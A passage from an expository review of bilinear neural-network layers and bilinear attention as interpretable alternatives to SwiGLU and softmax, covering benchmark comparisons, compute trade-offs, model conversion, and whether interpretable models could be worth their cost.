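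He then fine-tuned each model once on language-understanding tasks. The bilinear model scored 83.79 on the GLUE benchmark, against 83.80 for ReLU and 84.36 for SwiGLU. On the harder SuperGLUE it scored 73.81, between ReLU's 72.76 and SwiGLU's 74.56. It had the highest exact-match score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but it led SwiGLU by 0.4 points, about as much as scores are expected to vary between runs.

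Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated layers and attributed it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood. Without a theory, nobody can predict whether the small gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU will grow or shrink in larger models. Developers who didn't plan to read the weights had little reason to accept that gap. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU.

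### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They compared final losses after the same number of passes through the data and after the same training time.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

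With equal data, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. With equal time, the difference almost disappeared because the bilinear model saved time by not calculating Swish. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is plentiful, and report similar results at every size they tried.

The equal-time result may not hold for much larger models. Calculating Swish takes time proportional to a layer's width, while multiplying by a square weight matrix takes time proportional to the width squared. A bilinear layer, which skips Swish, therefore saves a smaller share of the time as width grows. Abohwo and Mosen's timings of single gated layers, on batches of 2,048 inputs, fit this pattern.

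| Layer width | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Extra time for SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.51 ms | 0.56 ms | 10% |
| 512 | 1.34 ms | 1.43 ms | 6% |
| 1,024 | 5.03 ms | 5.13 ms | 2% |
| 2,048 | 16.68 ms | 16.98 ms | 2% |

A 2% saving in time wouldn't make up for needing 6% more data. The timings also depend on the code. The layer that Abohwo and Mosen designed ran faster than the bilinear one at the largest width, although it does more arithmetic. Pearce and colleagues say that fused kernels, which combine several operations into one step on the processor, might change their own comparison.

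### Removing the gate from a trained model

Developers may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, an openly available model with SwiGLU layers, by gradually removing the gate. They used a version of Swish with an adjustable parameter:

Swish_β(x) = x · sigmoid(βx).

Many current models use β = 1. When β is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the function is x/2, which makes the layer bilinear apart from a constant factor. Lowering β from 1 to 0 gradually makes the layer bilinear. For an input of −3, the function gives −0.14 when β is 1, −0.55 when it is 0.5, and −1.5 when it is 0.

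Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of FineWeb text, then trained the bilinear version on another 280 million. They gave an unconverted copy the same extra training so that the change of data wouldn't distort the comparison. The converted model's loss ended about 0.05 higher, making its perplexity about 5% higher.

This gap is larger than the gaps between models trained from scratch. However, TinyLlama was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the conversion used only 0.013% as many, on a single GPU and with only one schedule. The gap was still narrowing when training stopped. Pearce and colleagues expect a better schedule and longer training to narrow it further. That seems likely, but they haven't shown that the gap would close.

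The result suggests that LLaMA-3-8B might also be made bilinear gradually. This casts doubt on the claim in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that the model would have to be pre-trained from scratch because all 32 of its gated layers would change. A converted model still keeps its softmax attention, so only its MLP layers have exact tables of interactions. The loss also doesn't show whether the model has kept particular abilities, such as following instructions or writing code.

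### Replacing attention as well

*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* provides the main evidence on language models whose MLP and attention layers are both bilinear. Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs then compared how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

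The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. Bilinear attention performed slightly worse, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches than the standard one. These results agree with the earlier experiments, in which bilinear MLP layers were only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

The 4% counts the extra training batches but not the extra parameters. Bilinear attention uses two sets of query and key matrices, which gave the models about 10% more parameters. At the size of one released model, which has 18 layers and a 1,152-dimensional residual stream, the additional matrices would contain 2 × 1,152² × 18 weights, or about 48 million. If training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times batches, the fully bilinear model needed about 1.04 × 1.10 = 1.14 times as much.

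To check whether the extra matrices gave bilinear attention an unfair advantage, Riggs tested differential attention, a published method that also uses more than one attention pattern. Differential attention did about 100% worse, despite published claims that it saves data and parameters. Riggs suspects a problem with scale, settings or code, so the question remains open.

Softmax attention also ran much faster because it used a highly optimised routine, and Riggs had no equivalent for bilinear attention. Riggs therefore assumed that both took the same time per step. This is reasonable for estimating what better code might achieve, but training the bilinear models today would take longer than the assumption implies.

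The bilinear versions were much worse in earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, but Riggs doesn't think they improve with scale. The training code came from a project where other people had tuned the settings for softmax attention at exactly that size, which probably put the bilinear versions at a disadvantage. The same settings might have affected the larger models too. A fair comparison would tune each architecture separately at several sizes.

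Riggs estimates that this form of attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. The range is a personal judgement based on one run per combination, and it seems about right for models of this size. The 15% figure is close to the 14% calculated above. The 10% improvement depends either on finding better forms of polynomial attention, which Riggs considers likely because this one is nearly the simplest possible, or on bilinear attention being more efficient for long texts.

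### The trade between cost and expressiveness

Softmax attention compares every position with every other. For n tokens and a head with d dimensions, calculating the scores takes n²d multiplications, and averaging the values takes another n²d. Doubling the number of tokens therefore quadruples the number of multiplications.

Bilinear attention can avoid the comparison of every pair. If q₁ and q₂ are the two queries at one position and k₁ and k₂ are the two keys at another, then

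(q₁·k₁)(q₂·k₂) = (q₁ ⊗ q₂)·(k₁ ⊗ k₂),

where ⊗ forms a list of all d² products between the entries of two vectors. The product of two scores is therefore a single dot product between longer vectors. Write q̃ᵢ and k̃ⱼ for these longer vectors and vⱼ for the value at position j. If every position can attend to every other, the output at position i is

Σⱼ (q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ)vⱼ = q̃ᵢᵀ(Σⱼ k̃ⱼvⱼᵀ).

The sum in the brackets is a table with d² rows and d columns, and it is the same for every i. Building it takes nd³ multiplications, and using it at every position takes another nd³, so the work now grows in proportion to the length of the text. Softmax doesn't allow this rearrangement, because it applies an exponential to each score before adding.

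The two methods take the same number of multiplications when 2n²d = 2nd³, or n = d². For a head with 128 dimensions, this is 16,384 tokens. Riggs derives the same condition and writes the threshold as 1.6 × 10⁴, but then misstates it in words as 1,600 tokens. At 1,600 tokens, the rearranged method would take about ten times as many multiplications as softmax attention. At a million tokens, it would take about 61 times fewer.

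This derivation leaves out the causal mask. A single table for the whole text would include information from later tokens, which the mask is meant to exclude. A running table, with k̃ᵢvᵢᵀ added at each position, avoids this. The work still grows in proportion to n, but the updates have to happen in order, which uses a GPU inefficiently. A program can reduce this problem by splitting the text into chunks, comparing tokens directly within each chunk and using the table for everything before it.

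The mask also helps softmax attention, because a program that skips the masked pairs does about half the work. This moves the crossover to 2d², or 32,768 tokens. The running table for one head contains 128³ numbers, about 2.1 million. When a model with softmax attention generates text, each head usually stores a key and a value for every token, which together contain 256 numbers. Softmax attention therefore needs less memory than the table until the text reaches 8,192 tokens.

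Bilinear attention gives up some expressiveness in return. Before masking, its score table has a rank of at most d², because each entry is a dot product between vectors with d² entries. A softmax attention table can have a rank as high as n, the number of tokens. The limit therefore only matters for texts longer than d² = 16,384 tokens, which is also the length at which the rearrangement starts to save work without a mask.

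As a simplified example, suppose a head has to find one matching token among n. All queries, keys and values are vectors of length 1 in random directions in d dimensions, except that the matching token's two keys equal the two queries. The match gets a weight of 1, and each other token gets a positive or negative weight of about 1/d. The unwanted values then add up to a vector of length about √n/d, which is as long as the matching token's value when n = d², or 16,384 tokens for d = 128. With softmax and the same number of tokens, the match still receives 99.5% of the attention if it scores 15 and the other tokens score 0.

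Trained heads don't use random directions, so they might avoid much of this noise. But bilinear attention may have difficulty picking out one token at the same text lengths where it starts to need less compute than standard attention. An experiment on long texts would have to measure both speed and accuracy.

### Playing video games

Bilinear layers have also worked in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) replaced the ReLU layers with bilinear ones in a simplified version of IMPALA, an image-processing network that chooses actions in video games. Each bilinear layer applies two sets of filters to the image and multiplies the results.

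Oozeer and colleagues trained both versions on Maze, Heist, Plunder and Dodgeball, four games from ProcGen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. The bilinear network matched the ReLU network and sometimes did better, generally learning faster and reaching higher scores. However, its predictions of future reward explained less of the variation. They used only the easy levels, and the bilinear network's second set of filters may have given it an advantage unless the two networks had the same number of parameters.

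The maze-solving network still reached the cheese in almost every maze when the researchers kept only one eigenvector per action in the final bilinear layer. They also report that two eigenvectors per output channel were enough to restore full performance in the convolutional layers, but this result is less informative. Each channel multiplies just two filters, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and keeping both removes nothing.

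### Compromises

Abohwo and Mosen tried to recover SwiGLU's performance without losing the readable weights. Their layer replaces the Swish function with

σ(x) = (x − c · sgn(x)) / (1 + λ|x|),

where sgn(x) is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of x, c is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. For inputs near zero the function is almost linear, but it flattens out for large ones, so an input of 1 becomes 0.66 and an input of 10 becomes 1.67. They call the function signed quadratic shrink (SQS) and compared it with other gates on two image datasets and TinyStories.

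| Gate | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 97.8% | 84.6% | 1.9065 |
| ReLU | 97.7% | 84.2% | 1.9021 |
| GELU | 97.9% | 86.8% | 1.9061 |
| Swish | 97.8% | 86.8% | 1.9042 |
| SQS | 97.9% | 86.2% | 1.9020 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear network was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than SwiGLU, the clearest loss of performance in any of these comparisons. SQS recovered most of the difference. The language results are weak evidence, because the best and worst losses differ by only 0.0045 and the models were so small that all of them wrote barely coherent stories.

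SQS therefore seems useful for small image classifiers. But the gate shrinks an input of 1 by a third, so a researcher proving a bound on the output would have to account for this shrinkage separately.

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and make only the interpretation tool bilinear. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained bilinear autoencoders on a model's activations. These were an earlier form of the quadratic autoencoders already described. Each feature is the product of two dot products with the activation vector x, (l·x)(r·x), and the autoencoder tries to reconstruct all the pairwise products xᵢxⱼ instead of x.

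A vector with 1,000 entries has a million such products, but training doesn't require writing out the reconstruction, because the error depends on the feature activations, the length of x, and the overlaps between features. The overlap between features i and j is (lᵢ·lⱼ)(rᵢ·rⱼ).

Dooms and Gauderis used only the autoencoder's weights to find subspaces in which the first digits of years form a circle, different senses of "new" form a triangle, and verb negation and conjunctions form simpler clusters. They used real inputs to display these shapes.

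This approach doesn't affect the model's performance, and it can be used on already trained models. However, the weights belong to the autoencoder, so they show how the model represents information, not how its layers combine it. The method therefore can't replace a bilinear layer's exact table of interactions. Dooms and Gauderis call it an initial step.

### What nobody has tested

The largest published language model with bilinear layers seems to be the converted TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. The largest models with bilinear attention seem to be Riggs's, with 500 million parameters. Both sizes are small by current standards.

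Researchers normally estimate how an architecture will perform at larger sizes by fitting a scaling law, a curve that relates loss to computation across many training runs. Riggs hasn't done this for bilinear transformers. Even if the gap in loss between two architectures stays constant as models grow, the percentage of extra computation needed to close it usually rises, because each doubling of computation lowers the loss by less. A model that is 0.01 behind needs about 7% more computation to catch up if doubling lowers the loss by 0.1, but about 15% more if doubling lowers it by only 0.05.

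Bilinear language models also haven't been tested in post-training, the further training that developers usually do to make a model follow instructions and solve problems. The closest test is Shazeer's fine-tuning on older benchmarks. Bilinear layers might be less stable during post-training because doubling their input quadruples their output. The problem may be manageable, since the output of a SwiGLU layer grows in nearly the same way when the gate's input is large and positive. But Swish also damps large negative inputs, which a bilinear layer doesn't do.

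The experiments also don't show how well bilinear attention works on long texts, where it should save the most computation. A reader of Riggs's post suggested that how fast a model runs might matter more to customers than how fast it trains. Running faster would also require efficient code for bilinear attention.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that evidence is mounting that polynomial models can be "in the same league" as the best architectures. This claim is fair for the MLP layers, but for models that also use bilinear attention, it depends largely on Riggs's four runs, which measured only loss.

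### Whether the gap matters

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have no incentive to adopt polynomial models at scale if they couldn't match standard ones. They argue that the models would still be valuable as test beds, because they do real tasks and researchers can analyse them exactly. A method that can't explain a small bilinear model, where every interaction is available, will probably fail on an ordinary model too. Small research models also don't need to be efficient, so an extra 15% in training costs would hardly matter.

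A method that works on bilinear models might still fail on standard ones. Results about MLP layers are more likely to transfer, because SwiGLU also multiplies two linear maps of its input. But Swish brings the product close to zero when the gate's input is strongly negative, and whether this happens depends on all the active features. Results about attention are less likely to transfer, because positions in bilinear attention don't compete for a fixed total of attention weight, as they do under softmax. The distractors that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depend on that competition, so a model without softmax can't help explain them.

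Researchers could test this with the TinyLlama conversion by finding a circuit in the converted model's weights, then intervening on the original model to check whether it uses the same one. If most circuits appeared in both models, bilinear models would be much more convincing test beds.

Riggs argues instead that bilinear models could be useful products even if they never match the largest general models. Mistakes do little harm when a model writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but a self-driving car needs to be reliable. Its maker might accept a less efficient model in return for understanding it. That model could also be much smaller than a general one, because it has only one task.

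*Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* extends the argument to banks, electricity grids and medicine. The post notes that medical-image networks have only about 10 to 150 million parameters. At that size, many companies could afford ten times the training cost. The post predicts a multibillion-dollar industry for completely interpretable models, even if they are ten times less efficient.

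Meeting the condition is much harder than accepting the loss in performance. The same post says that researchers don't yet know how to define features, circuits or simplicity in these models, and that further constraints to make them interpretable could reduce their efficiency. A buyer would also care about accuracy on the specific task, and the Fashion-MNIST result suggests it may be lower. Even so, the post is right to put better interpretation ahead of larger training runs. The known performance losses are small enough for research, and a bilinear model has little to offer a hospital or a bank until someone can explain what it does.
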